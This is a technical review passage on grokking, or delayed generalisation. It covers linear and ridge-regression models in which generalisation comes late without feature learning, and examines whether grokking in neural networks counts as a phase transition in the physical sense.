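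## Grokking in linear models, where no features are learned

A linear model's features, and so its kernel, stay fixed throughout training. If such a model generalises long after it has fitted its training data, feature learning can't be the reason.

Researchers have found delays of this kind in several linear models. In some, weight decay slowly removes random starting weights that fitting the training data cannot correct. In others, fitting the data corrects every weight, but some very slowly.

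### Weights that the training data do not reach

Suppose a model has two inputs and computes $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The target is $y=x_1$, so the right weights are $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. In every training example $x_2$ happens to be zero, while $x_1^2$ averages 1. This average is the eigenvalue of the data in the $x_1$ direction, and it sets how fast the model learns there. If the training loss is half the mean squared error, gradient descent with weight decay gives

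$$w_1\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_1-\eta\,(w_1-1),\qquad w_2\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_2 .$$

The training error has no influence on $w_2$. Only weight decay changes it.

Let training start from $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. The error in $w_1$ shrinks by about 1% per step, and $w_2$ shrinks by 0.001%. For a squared error to fall ten-thousandfold, the weight's own error has to fall a hundredfold. That takes $\ln(100)/0.01$, or about 460 steps, for $w_1$ and $\ln(100)/0.00001$, or about 460,000 steps, for $w_2$. (Weight decay also leaves $w_1$ about 0.1% below its target, which hardly matters here.)

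If both inputs vary independently in the test data, each with an average square of 1, the mean squared test error is $(w_1-1)^2+w_2^2$. After 460 steps the training error has fallen from 1 to about 0.0001, but the test error is still 0.99. The test error then halves about every 35,000 steps.

The example fits the general idea of Liu and colleagues, since weight decay ends the delay and the norm falls from about 1.41 to 1 after the model fits the training data. But their delay formula predicts generalisation after $\ln(1.41)/(\eta\lambda)$, or about 35,000 steps, and by then the test error has only halved. The formula assumes that every weight shrinks, whereas here the training gradient holds $w_1$ in place.

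The same thing happens without a missing input whenever a model has more weights than examples. If it has 1,000 weights, 100 examples cover at most 100 directions, so at least 900 directions get no correction from the data. The model eventually generalises only if the target has little weight in those directions. If the right value of $w_2$ were 1 instead of 0, weight decay would increase the test error. Starting from zero weights would remove the delay, because there would be no initial weight in those directions to decay.

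### A proof of late generalisation

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) formalise this mechanism for ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay). They prove that the model fits its training data early, that its test loss stays high long afterwards, and that the test loss eventually becomes small. They describe this as the first proof to cover all three stages. The theorems of Lyu and colleagues and of Boursier and colleagues cover a wider range of networks but do not establish that the test loss starts high and ends low.

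The model has $m$ features and $n$ examples, with $m$ larger than $n$. Each starting weight is random with variance ν², the teacher's weights are $w^*$, and no feature vector is longer than $b$. Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and $t_2$ the first step at which the test loss is no more than some level $c\ge\varepsilon$. With high probability,

$$t_1\le\frac{1}{2\eta\kappa}\ln\frac{6b^2\lVert w_0\rVert^2}{\varepsilon},\qquad
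t_2\ge\frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\left(\sqrt{c/\mu}+\lVert w^*\rVert\right)^2}.$$

Here $w_0$ is the vector of starting weights, κ is the data's eigenvalue in the slowest direction that the training examples cover, and μ is the smallest eigenvalue over all possible inputs. The product $(m-n)\nu^2$ is roughly the squared size of the part of $w_0$ that lies in directions the training examples don't cover.

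Weight decay appears only in the bound on $t_2$, so decreasing λ can make the delay arbitrarily long. Both bounds depend logarithmically on the starting variance. For the final stage, the theorem also requires λ to be small enough not to spoil the fit, and $n$ to be at least of order $b^4\lVert w^*\rVert^4/\varepsilon^2$.

Xu and colleagues checked the bounds with 100 examples, 1,000 normally distributed features, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and a threshold of 0.01 for both training and test loss. A version of the bounds for this kind of data predicts that training loss will reach 0.01 within about 1,500 steps and that test loss will stay above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. The measured times changed with λ, ν² and the amount of data much as the formulas predict.

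However, the test criterion in this experiment is very easy to meet. The teacher has norm 1 and each feature has variance 1/1,000, so a student that outputs zero for every input would have a test loss of about 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The delay ends when the random initial weights have decayed, whether or not the student has learned anything about the teacher.

When features vary equally in every direction, the theorem cannot guarantee a lower loss than always predicting zero. That guarantee would require on the order of $m^2$ examples, but the theorem assumes fewer than $m$. It can give a stronger guarantee for data that vary mainly in a few directions, because a small sample can cover those directions.

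The check on non-linear networks has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU network with 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons on 50 examples. Changing the weight decay, the amount of data, the width and the starting scale affected the two times qualitatively as it did in ridge regression. But the correct answer was zero for every input, so the network could generalise simply if its output shrank towards zero.

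They also trained a network with random, fixed hidden neurons to imitate a single ReLU neuron, so that it had something to learn. Weaker weight decay again delayed generalisation. Larger starting weights widened the gap between training and test loss without noticeably lengthening the delay.

### Delays without weight decay

In the linear model of Levi and colleagues, generalisation can come late without new features or weight decay. A student learns a linear teacher from $n$ noiseless examples, each with $d$ independent, normally distributed inputs. When the ratio $r=d/n$ is below 1, the examples cover every direction in the input space, but some only weakly.

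In a direction where the data have eigenvalue κ, the student's squared error shrinks as $e^{-4\eta\kappa t}$. The test loss includes this error in full, while the training loss multiplies it by κ. When κ is small, the error therefore shrinks slowly but adds little to the training loss.

For large $d$ and $n$, the smallest eigenvalue is $(1-\sqrt r)^2$. Late in training, both losses fall at the rate $4\eta(1-\sqrt r)^2$, and the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt r)^2$. The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up this factor:

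$$\Delta t\approx\frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt r)\big)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt r)^2}.$$

With η = 0.01, this gives about 41 steps at $r=0.1$, 720 at $r=0.5$ and 56,000 at $r=0.9$. The delay grows without limit as the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs.

Levi and colleagues derive the formula for a very small accuracy threshold, so the threshold does not appear in it. At practical thresholds, the delay does depend on the threshold. In their experiments, a prediction counts as correct when its squared error is below 0.001. With that threshold and $r=0.9$, their fuller expressions for the two losses give a delay of roughly 20,000 steps. Lowering the threshold to 0.000001 increases the delay to roughly 43,000 steps.

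The threshold therefore causes the sudden jump in accuracy and has some effect on the length of the delay, but it does not create the gap between the losses. At $r=0.9$, the test loss ends up about 380 times the training loss, however one measures accuracy.

The weight norm does not explain this delay either. The student's starting weights come from the same distribution as the teacher's weights, so its norm is about the same after training as before. Multiplying its starting weights by a constant only rescales both losses, which has the same effect as changing the threshold.

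When $r$ is above 1, some directions have no data, and without weight decay the test loss never falls below $1-1/r$ of its starting value, which is a third at $r=1.5$. Weak decay lowers that minimum to about a sixth, according to the formula Levi and colleagues give for this case. Decay removes the student's random weights in the directions without data, but some loss remains because the student can't learn the teacher's weights there.

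Delays near a critical amount of data also occur in classification. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) reports grokking that needs no regularisation and does not depend on rounding errors. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, describe the earlier paper's setting as logistic classification close to the point where a linear boundary can just separate the classes. Nearly flat directions in the loss slow training near that point.

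Gning and Dohmatob's own model also groks without weight decay. One "core" input equals the label, +1 or −1, multiplied by a small number $h$. The other $d$ inputs are noise. The model is

$$f(x)=uv\,x_{\text{core}}+w\cdot z,$$

where $z$ is the list of noise inputs. With $n$ examples and $d$ slightly below $n$, the weights $w$ soon fit most of the training labels by chance. The core's contribution, $\theta=huv$, grows slowly because its gradient is proportional to $h$. If θ starts at $\theta_0$ and has to reach δ for the desired test accuracy, the time without weight decay is about

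$$t\approx\frac{1}{2h\,(1-d/n)}\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)} .$$

In one of their settings, with $n=400$, $d=360$ and $h=0.01$, reaching 95% test accuracy requires δ of about 0.83. Starting from $\theta_0=0.001$, reaching that accuracy would take about 4,300 units of continuous gradient-flow time. Each tenfold reduction in $\theta_0$ adds about 1,150 units.

Weight decay lengthens this delay because it limits the growth of $u$ and $v$. With λ = 0.001 at these settings, the model never reaches 95%. On arithmetic tables, by contrast, moderately stronger decay makes generalisation happen earlier.

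The product $uv$ makes the model only a partial test of the feature-learning account. The model's output is linear in the inputs but not in the weights, so its kernel changes as $u$ and $v$ grow, as in the layerwise linear models of Nam and colleagues. Replacing $uv$ with a single weight would keep the kernel constant, but the weak core input would still be slow to learn, so a delay would remain.

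Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, studied a linear classifier with fixed features and no weight decay. Its score is $w\cdot x+b$, and the best boundary between the classes passes through the origin, so the bias $b$ should have no effect. Late in training, the points nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these points than the other, the imbalance pushes $b$ away from zero, to about half the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts.

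The boundary then lies at distance $|b|/\lVert w\rVert$ from the origin. The bias settles at a fixed value while $\lVert w\rVert$ grows only as the logarithm of time, so the boundary returns to its correct position extremely slowly. In the most unbalanced runs, test accuracy fell to 50% and recovered only after about a million passes through the data, with the norm rising throughout the recovery.

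These figures come from test points placed very close to the boundary. In one comparison, accuracy on ordinary test points approached 100% within about 100 passes. Vedantam and colleagues also trained a deep network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. The bias of its output neuron moved as the theory predicts, but test accuracy stayed close to 100%, and they write that they "do not observe grokking in its usual form".

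### Examples outside neural networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced grokking in linear regression by carefully choosing the data and starting weights. The model had to predict the sign of a number $x$ from the features $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $\sin(100x)$. They gave it two training points and set the starting weights to 0.0005 for $x$ and 0.9 for the other three features. The model fitted the two points after about 20 passes, but its accuracy on new points caught up only after about 2,000. There was no grokking without weight decay.

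This resembles the two-weight example, with large starting weights on features that two training points can't rule out. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they needed very specific conditions to get a clear delay.

They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict the value at a new point from its similarity to the training points. One task was a parity problem in which three inputs determined the answer and 37 were random noise. The delay appeared while an optimiser was adjusting the similarity measure, making it less sensitive to the irrelevant inputs and more sensitive to the relevant ones.

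Such a similarity measure is a kernel, so these Gaussian processes did learn features in the relevant sense. They show that grokking can happen without a neural network, but not that it can happen with a fixed kernel. Grokking in the classification tasks disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the complexity penalty from the objective.

Their explanation broadens the one by Liu and colleagues. A complicated solution that fits the data is easy to reach from the start, a simple one is harder to reach, and a penalty on complexity slowly moves the model from the complicated solution to the simple one. They do not claim that this covers every case, and the linear models that grok without any penalty are exceptions.

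### Whether modular arithmetic has the same cause

Feature learning is therefore not necessary for grokking in the broad sense of a long delay before generalisation. Supporters of the feature-learning account can reply that similar curves may have different causes. Gning and Dohmatob make this point about their own model, in which different combinations of settings produce similar curves for different reasons.

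The reply is strong for modular addition, where the initial kernel of a wide network does not reflect which sums have the same answer. When much of the addition table is missing from the training data, a linear model built on that kernel has no solution that generalises well, so weight decay cannot lead to one. Gning and Dohmatob cite Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) for establishing limits on what fixed-kernel predictors can do on this task. They also describe work by Mallinar and colleagues (2025), who found grokking on modular arithmetic in recursive feature machines, which are not neural networks but do revise their features during training.

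The test loss provides another reason to separate the cases. In the model of Levi and colleagues without weight decay,

$$\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{dt}=-4\eta\,L_{\text{train}},$$

so the test loss can never rise. In the division run of Power and colleagues, it rose for most of the delay. A linear model can show such a rise if its labels contain noise or a pattern that its features cannot express, so a rise does not prove that a network is learning features. It does rule out the simplest linear explanation.

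If leftover random starting weights cause the delay, subtracting the network's initial output should remove it, because a linear model trained without weight decay then behaves as if it had started from zero. Kumar and colleagues did this in their polynomial task, and their networks still grokked. Leftover starting weights therefore cannot explain that delay, but slow learning in directions that the training data covers weakly still could.

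The amount of data also affects the delay differently across models and tasks. In Xu and colleagues' ridge regression, using fewer examples lengthens the delay mainly because the model fits them sooner. In Power and colleagues' reordering task, removing data postponed generalisation, while the fitting time stayed within the same range. Levi and colleagues' model is closer to Power and colleagues' result, because its generalisation slows sharply as $n$ falls towards $d$. The comparison can therefore rule out only some linear explanations.

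A more direct test would use networks saved at intervals during the delay. Researchers could freeze each network's hidden layers, reset its final layer to zero and retrain that layer on the original training examples. If the retrained layer generalised even with features from networks saved long before the late rise in accuracy, those features would already have been good enough, and the old final layer would have caused the delay, as in a linear model. If it generalised only with features from networks saved near the rise, the features would have caused the delay.

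Chou and colleagues ran a similar test on MNIST, where the features got worse during the delay. The corresponding experiment on modular addition would be more decisive if researchers also trained the network's linear approximation on the same sums, with the same weight decay and for much longer than the original delay. If the approximation eventually generalised, that would show that the task does not need new features.

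## Whether the change is a phase transition in the physical sense

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition because test accuracy rises suddenly. In physics, the term has a stronger meaning that concerns how a system's behaviour changes as the system grows. A single accuracy curve cannot show that grokking is a phase transition in this sense.

### What a physical claim requires

To identify a phase transition, a physicist needs an order parameter, a control variable such as temperature or the amount of data, and a way to enlarge the system without changing what kind of system it is. In a finite system with random fluctuations, the average order parameter changes smoothly with the control variable. A true jump or kink appears only in the limit of infinite size, so the evidence for a transition is a change that gets sharper as the system grows.

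Suppose a system of size $d$ has two possible states, and the action per unit of size is lower in the second by an amount $h$. The probability of finding the system in the second state is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-dh}} .$$

The curve rises from 10% to 90% as $h$ increases by $4.4/d$, which is 0.44 for a system of size $d=10$ and 0.0044 for $d=1{,}000$. Another system might follow the $d=10$ curve at every size, which physicists call a smooth crossover. The two systems look identical at $d=10$, so a curve from one network, however steep, can't show whether the curve would get steeper in larger networks.

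A first-order transition also requires coexisting states, such as two separate groups of neurons or networks at the same settings. Each state should be able to persist for a while after the other has become more favourable (metastability). The change then happens at a different point depending on the direction in which the settings are varied (hysteresis). Rubin and colleagues found coexisting groups of neurons and a change that sharpened with size, but did not test for hysteresis.

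Their theory compares fully trained networks and leaves out training time. A critical amount of data could therefore determine whether a network eventually generalises without determining how long it takes.

### A critical amount of data

One early theory does connect the two. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues studied much the same embedding-and-decoder model of addition in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), which preceded *Omnigrok*. If $E_6+E_8=E_5+E_9$, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 must also answer 14 for 5 + 9. They call such a set of four numbers a parallelogram. Their order parameter is the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings form, about 0 for random embeddings and 1 for evenly spaced ones.

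The theory assumes that the decoder fits every training example and never gives two different inputs the same output. Any two training sums with the same answer therefore give an equation that the embeddings must satisfy. For the numbers 0 to 3, the sums 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 require $E_0+E_2=2E_1$, while 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 require $E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2$. Together, these equations make the embeddings evenly spaced. If the training set also contains 2 + 2, the network can answer 1 + 3 without having seen it. If 1 + 2 is missing from the training set, no equation includes $E_3$, and the network has no basis for answering 1 + 3.

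For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that the chance of a random training set forcing even spacing rises steeply when the set covers around 40% of the table. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to form 95% of the parallelograms also changed sharply at around that fraction.

To follow training over time, Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with an effective loss that measures how far the embeddings are from satisfying the equations. Under gradient descent, each pattern of error decays exponentially. If the slowest relevant pattern decays at rate κ, the time to generalise is proportional to $1/(\eta\kappa)$, where η is the learning rate. κ is usually zero below the critical amount of data, because some embeddings remain free, and grows with the training set above it. This explains why the delay lengthens as the training set shrinks towards the critical size, though the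 theory matches the measured times only qualitatively.

The comparison used only one table size and did not test for coexistence or hysteresis, so it cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover. The theory also implies that the threshold should change with table size, because the number of embeddings grows in proportion to the number of symbols, while the number of sums grows with the square of the number of symbols. A smaller share of a larger table should therefore be enough to determine the embeddings.

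Liu and colleagues also sorted networks into four "learning phases". In comprehension, training and test accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart. In grokking, both still pass 90%, but the gap is longer. In memorisation only training accuracy passes 90%, and in confusion neither does. When they mapped the phases across learning rates and weight decays, grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation. The maps are useful for choosing settings, but their boundaries depend on the cut-offs they chose. Two otherwise indistinguishable networks with delays of 999 and 1,001 steps would fall in different phases.

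*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses a different cut-off, counting a network as grokking if it eventually generalises but has test accuracy below 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. The paper maps the four outcomes for the task $x^y$ modulo $m$, with $m$ from 97 to 1,997. As $m$ grew, memorisation disappeared and comprehension spread, while grokking occurred mainly at intermediate values. In these maps, enlarging the task mostly removed grokking and did not sharpen its boundaries.

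### A test across many sizes

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, by Bi, Zhang and colleagues, tests size scaling most directly. They used the same two-layer transformer throughout and varied the modulus $p$, which they treated as the system's size. The control variable was the fraction $f$ of the addition table used for training. They trained 50 networks at each setting, first with 13 primes from 53 to 251, then with six primes from 149 to 397 and more closely spaced fractions.

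Their order parameter comes from the network's last hidden representation of held-out sums:

$$m=\ln\frac{\text{variance in the five largest directions}}{\text{variance in all other directions}} .$$

It rises when the representation becomes concentrated in a few directions. The rise became steeper as $p$ increased.

To locate the transition, they calculated

$$U=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

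where the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 networks. This quantity depends on the shape of the distribution of $m$, not on its scale. At a transition, the curves of $U$ against $f$ for different sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed near $f=0.39$ in the first set of runs and 0.418 in the second, where the crossings were also closer together.

Bi and colleagues then asked whether the largest variance of $m$ between networks keeps growing with $p$ or levels off, as it would in a crossover. A power law fitted better than one simple levelling-off curve, and the evidence for the power law was stronger in the second set. But that set has only six sizes, and other crossover curves might fit as well.

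The training limit is another difficulty, because some networks near the boundary may only have needed longer. Every network had at most 40,000 steps, in batches of 512 examples. With 40% of the table, this allows more than 13,000 passes through the data at $p=53$ but only about 325 at $p=397$.

In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks on each of three fractions of the table for addition modulo 113, for up to 40,000 passes. None generalised with 25% of the table, 11 did with 30%, and all did with 40%. With 30%, the fastest network needed slightly more than 30,000 passes to reach 99% test accuracy, so a training limit of 30,000 passes would have changed the count from 11 to zero and moved the apparent threshold.

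Bi and colleagues leave open whether their transition is first-order or continuous. For the two largest primes, $U$ became negative near the boundary, which can happen at a first-order transition. For example, $U$ would be −0.67 if a fifth of the networks had the same high value of $m$ and the rest had zero. But a few extreme values can also make $U$ negative, and the measured distributions had one peak instead of two.

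A single peak does not rule out the transition that Rubin and colleagues describe. In their mixed phase, every network contains both kinds of neuron, and the specialised share changes gradually. The distribution of an order parameter calculated for the whole network could therefore have one peak even if the values for individual neurons form separate groups. The experiment also could not reveal hysteresis, because each network was trained from scratch at its own setting.

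### A transition in training time

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, place the transition in time instead. Their simplest model classifies points on a line as positive or negative. All positive points lie to the right of ε and all negative points to the left of −ε. The model learns only the position $b$ of the boundary between them.

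Without regularisation, gradient flow moves the boundary exponentially from its starting point $b_0$ towards the average $\bar x$ of the training inputs. Suppose it starts to the right of the smallest positive training example, $x_{\min}$. Training error reaches zero when the boundary passes $x_{\min}$, and test error reaches zero when it gets to ε. The delay between these events is

$$\Delta t=\ln\frac{x_{\min}-\bar x}{\varepsilon-\bar x}.$$

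With ε = 0.1, $x_{\min}=0.3$ and $\bar x=0.05$, the delay is about 1.6 units of time. Raising $\bar x$ to 0.099 increases it to about 5.3. If $\bar x$ is above 0.1, the boundary never moves far enough to classify all the test points correctly.

Just before the test error vanishes at time $t_\varepsilon$, it is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon-\bar x}{2}\,(t_\varepsilon-t).$$

The error is proportional to the time left before it reaches zero, so its critical exponent is 1. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition because the error reaches zero without a jump. Rubin and colleagues claim a first-order transition, but the two claims are compatible because the theories use different control variables and order parameters.

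The test error in this model has a kink because no test points lie between −ε and ε, so the error stops changing once the boundary enters that gap. A single changing number is enough to produce this kink, whereas phase transitions in physics normally come from many parts acting together. The model also has no sharp threshold in the amount of data. With ε = 0.1 and two training examples per class, the chance of reaching zero test error is about 20%, and it rises gradually as examples are added.

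Žunkovič and Ilievski connect the model's time-based description to large systems by mapping a problem with infinitely many inputs and examples to a classification problem with only a few dimensions. The map works only if the rule to be learned is local, meaning that each answer depends only on nearby inputs. Standard theory for non-local rules usually predicts a test error that falls as a power of time and never reaches zero. They also compared the model's predictions with networks learning a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its neighbours. A second-order transition has neither coexistence nor hysteresis, so these can't be used to test this claim.

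### Gradual progress before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer learning modular addition changes more gradually than it would in a sudden transition, where a good order parameter should stay flat and then jump. They worked out the wave-based method the transformer uses and measured its development during training. After memorising the examples, the network builds the general method while its training performance stays roughly constant. It then removes the memorising weights in a stage they call cleanup, and test accuracy rises.

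Nanda and colleagues still describe these changes as phase transitions, meaning rapid changes during training. They measured changes over time within a run, which does not test for size scaling, coexistence or hysteresis. Gradual progress is evidence against an abrupt change in the whole network when test accuracy jumps, but it is little help in judging whether fully trained networks undergo a transition as the amount of data varies.

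Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose another order parameter. They measure how evenly the last hidden layer's activity varies across its $d$ directions. If $q_k$ is the share of the variance in direction $k$, the spectral entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}q_k\ln q_k .$$

$H$ is 1 when every direction has an equal share of the variance and 0 when one direction has all of it. In ten transformers trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, $H$ had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 by the time test accuracy reached 99%. In five further runs, the fall in $H$ closely tracked the representation's gradual alignment with waves, consistent with earlier findings by Nanda and colleagues.

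Truong and colleagues' figures conflict with their report that every run crossed a critical threshold of $H = 0.609$ before generalising. They obtained the threshold by averaging $H$ at the moment of generalisation, when individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since $H$ falls steadily, a network that generalised at 0.654 had not yet reached 0.609. They used a different criterion, a fall of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, to calculate the reported average lead of 1,020 steps.

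They also tried to keep the entropy from falling during training by replacing each example's representation, at every step, with a mixture of 90% of its own and 10% of another example's. The average time to generalise rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. In a second version, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same path as in the ordinary runs, and 28 of 30 networks generalised, after an average of 22,664 steps.

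The norm-matched control shows that a change in total weight norm cannot explain the whole delay. It does not isolate the effect of entropy, because mixing in another example's representation also makes the correct answer harder to read and changes the gradients. Truong and colleagues acknowledge such side effects. They also report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first version generalised. If that is right, networks can generalise without crossing the threshold.

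Low entropy is not sufficient for generalisation either. A fully connected network trained on addition modulo 41 reached an entropy of 0.15 but had not generalised after 80,000 steps. The choice of layer may also matter, since Liu and colleagues found that a similar entropy measure, computed on a transformer's input embeddings, rose until generalisation and fell only afterwards.

Truong and colleagues compare their measure with one from *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss and colleagues, 2024), which tracks how far a network's weights can be compressed. They report that DeMoss and colleagues compressed networks by a factor of 30 to 40 and induced grokking by penalising the spectral entropy of the weight matrices. Compressibility could serve as an order parameter if a general rule has a shorter description than a list of memorised answers. But a fall in complexity during one run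 has the same limitation as a rise in accuracy, and Truong and colleagues mention no test of size scaling, coexistence or hysteresis in the 2024 paper.

The spectral-entropy experiments cover several tasks but include no systematic series of sizes and no search for coexisting states. Truong and colleagues predict hysteresis in a much later collapse of test accuracy that other researchers have reported, but they leave testing this prediction for future work.

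### Words in a small language model

Hong and Hong looked for a transition in a language model with 3.6 million weights, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They measured the length and variety of the words it produced, counted correct and incorrect words, and compared the word statistics with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Several measures changed together early in training, when the model began to produce recognisable words instead of random fragments. The training and validation losses showed no corresponding change.

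This differs from grokking because the change came early, not as a late improvement on unseen data after the model had fitted its training set. Counting correct words can also make gradual progress look sudden. If each letter is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a five-letter word is right 33% of the time. At 95% per letter, it is right 77% of the time. Hong and Hong's result shows a change in the model's output, but they studied only one model size, so it can't establish a phase transition in the physical sense.

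### Whether a barrier causes the delay

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that grokking is not a first-order transition. They compare the network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to reach their equilibrium arrangement. Fast training similarly leaves the network in a memorising state, from which it slowly moves towards a more stable state that generalises.

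To test the idea, they estimated the entropy

$$S(L,A)=\ln V(L,A),$$

where $V$ is the volume of weight settings with training loss $L$ and test accuracy $A$. If an entropy barrier separated memorising from generalising networks, far fewer weight settings would have intermediate test accuracy, and a network would rarely pass through them.

Zhang and colleagues sampled the weights with a method that keeps a running estimate of $S$ and pushes the network away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited. They applied it to a one-layer transformer on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67, two of which showed grokking, and found no barrier. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), which adopts the glass interpretation, adds that the generalising solutions occupied a much larger volume than the memorising ones. On this view, the delay occurs because ordinary optimisers are slow to reach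 the larger region, even without a barrier.

Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser from their sampling method, and it almost eliminated the delay on modular addition. It often reached generalising solutions with a high weight norm, which is further evidence that generalisation does not require a low one.

The missing barrier is weaker evidence against Rubin and colleagues than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Zhang and colleagues count all weight settings within fixed bounds equally, whereas large weights are less likely in the equilibrium of Rubin and colleagues. In the teacher–student theory, the barrier comes from the competition between this penalty on large weights and the benefit of fitting the data, so counting all settings equally could miss it. The theory also places the barrier between two states of a single neuron. If neurons cross it one at a time, the network's accuracy can pass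 through intermediate values even if there is no large barrier for the network as a whole.

All three tasks used the same modulus, so the experiment cannot show how the landscape changes with size. Bi and colleagues argue that the shared crossing point and the sharpening with size in their results fit a transition better than a general slowdown. Both descriptions could be partly right. The amount of data could determine which state is favoured, and slow relaxation could determine how long the network takes to reach it.

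Opus and Lu tried another method from the physics of disordered materials. They compared the weights of separately trained networks to see whether the distribution of similarities changed when the networks grokked. Hidden neurons have no fixed order, so each comparison first requires matching the neurons of one network to those of another. Their program reordered the weights but not the corresponding biases, which changed what the networks computed. The test was inconclusive under the rules they had registered in advance.

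A hysteresis experiment would address the barrier more directly. Researchers could take networks that have generalised, remove training examples in small steps and record the training set size at which test accuracy collapses. They could then take networks that have memorised a small training set, add examples in small steps and record the size at which they generalise. Varma and colleagues' "ungrokking" experiment already covers much of the first half. If the two thresholds differed, researchers could repeat the experiment with longer training and larger systems. The training time needed to close the gap should rise exponentially with system size if the barrier also grows with size, and more slowly otherwise.
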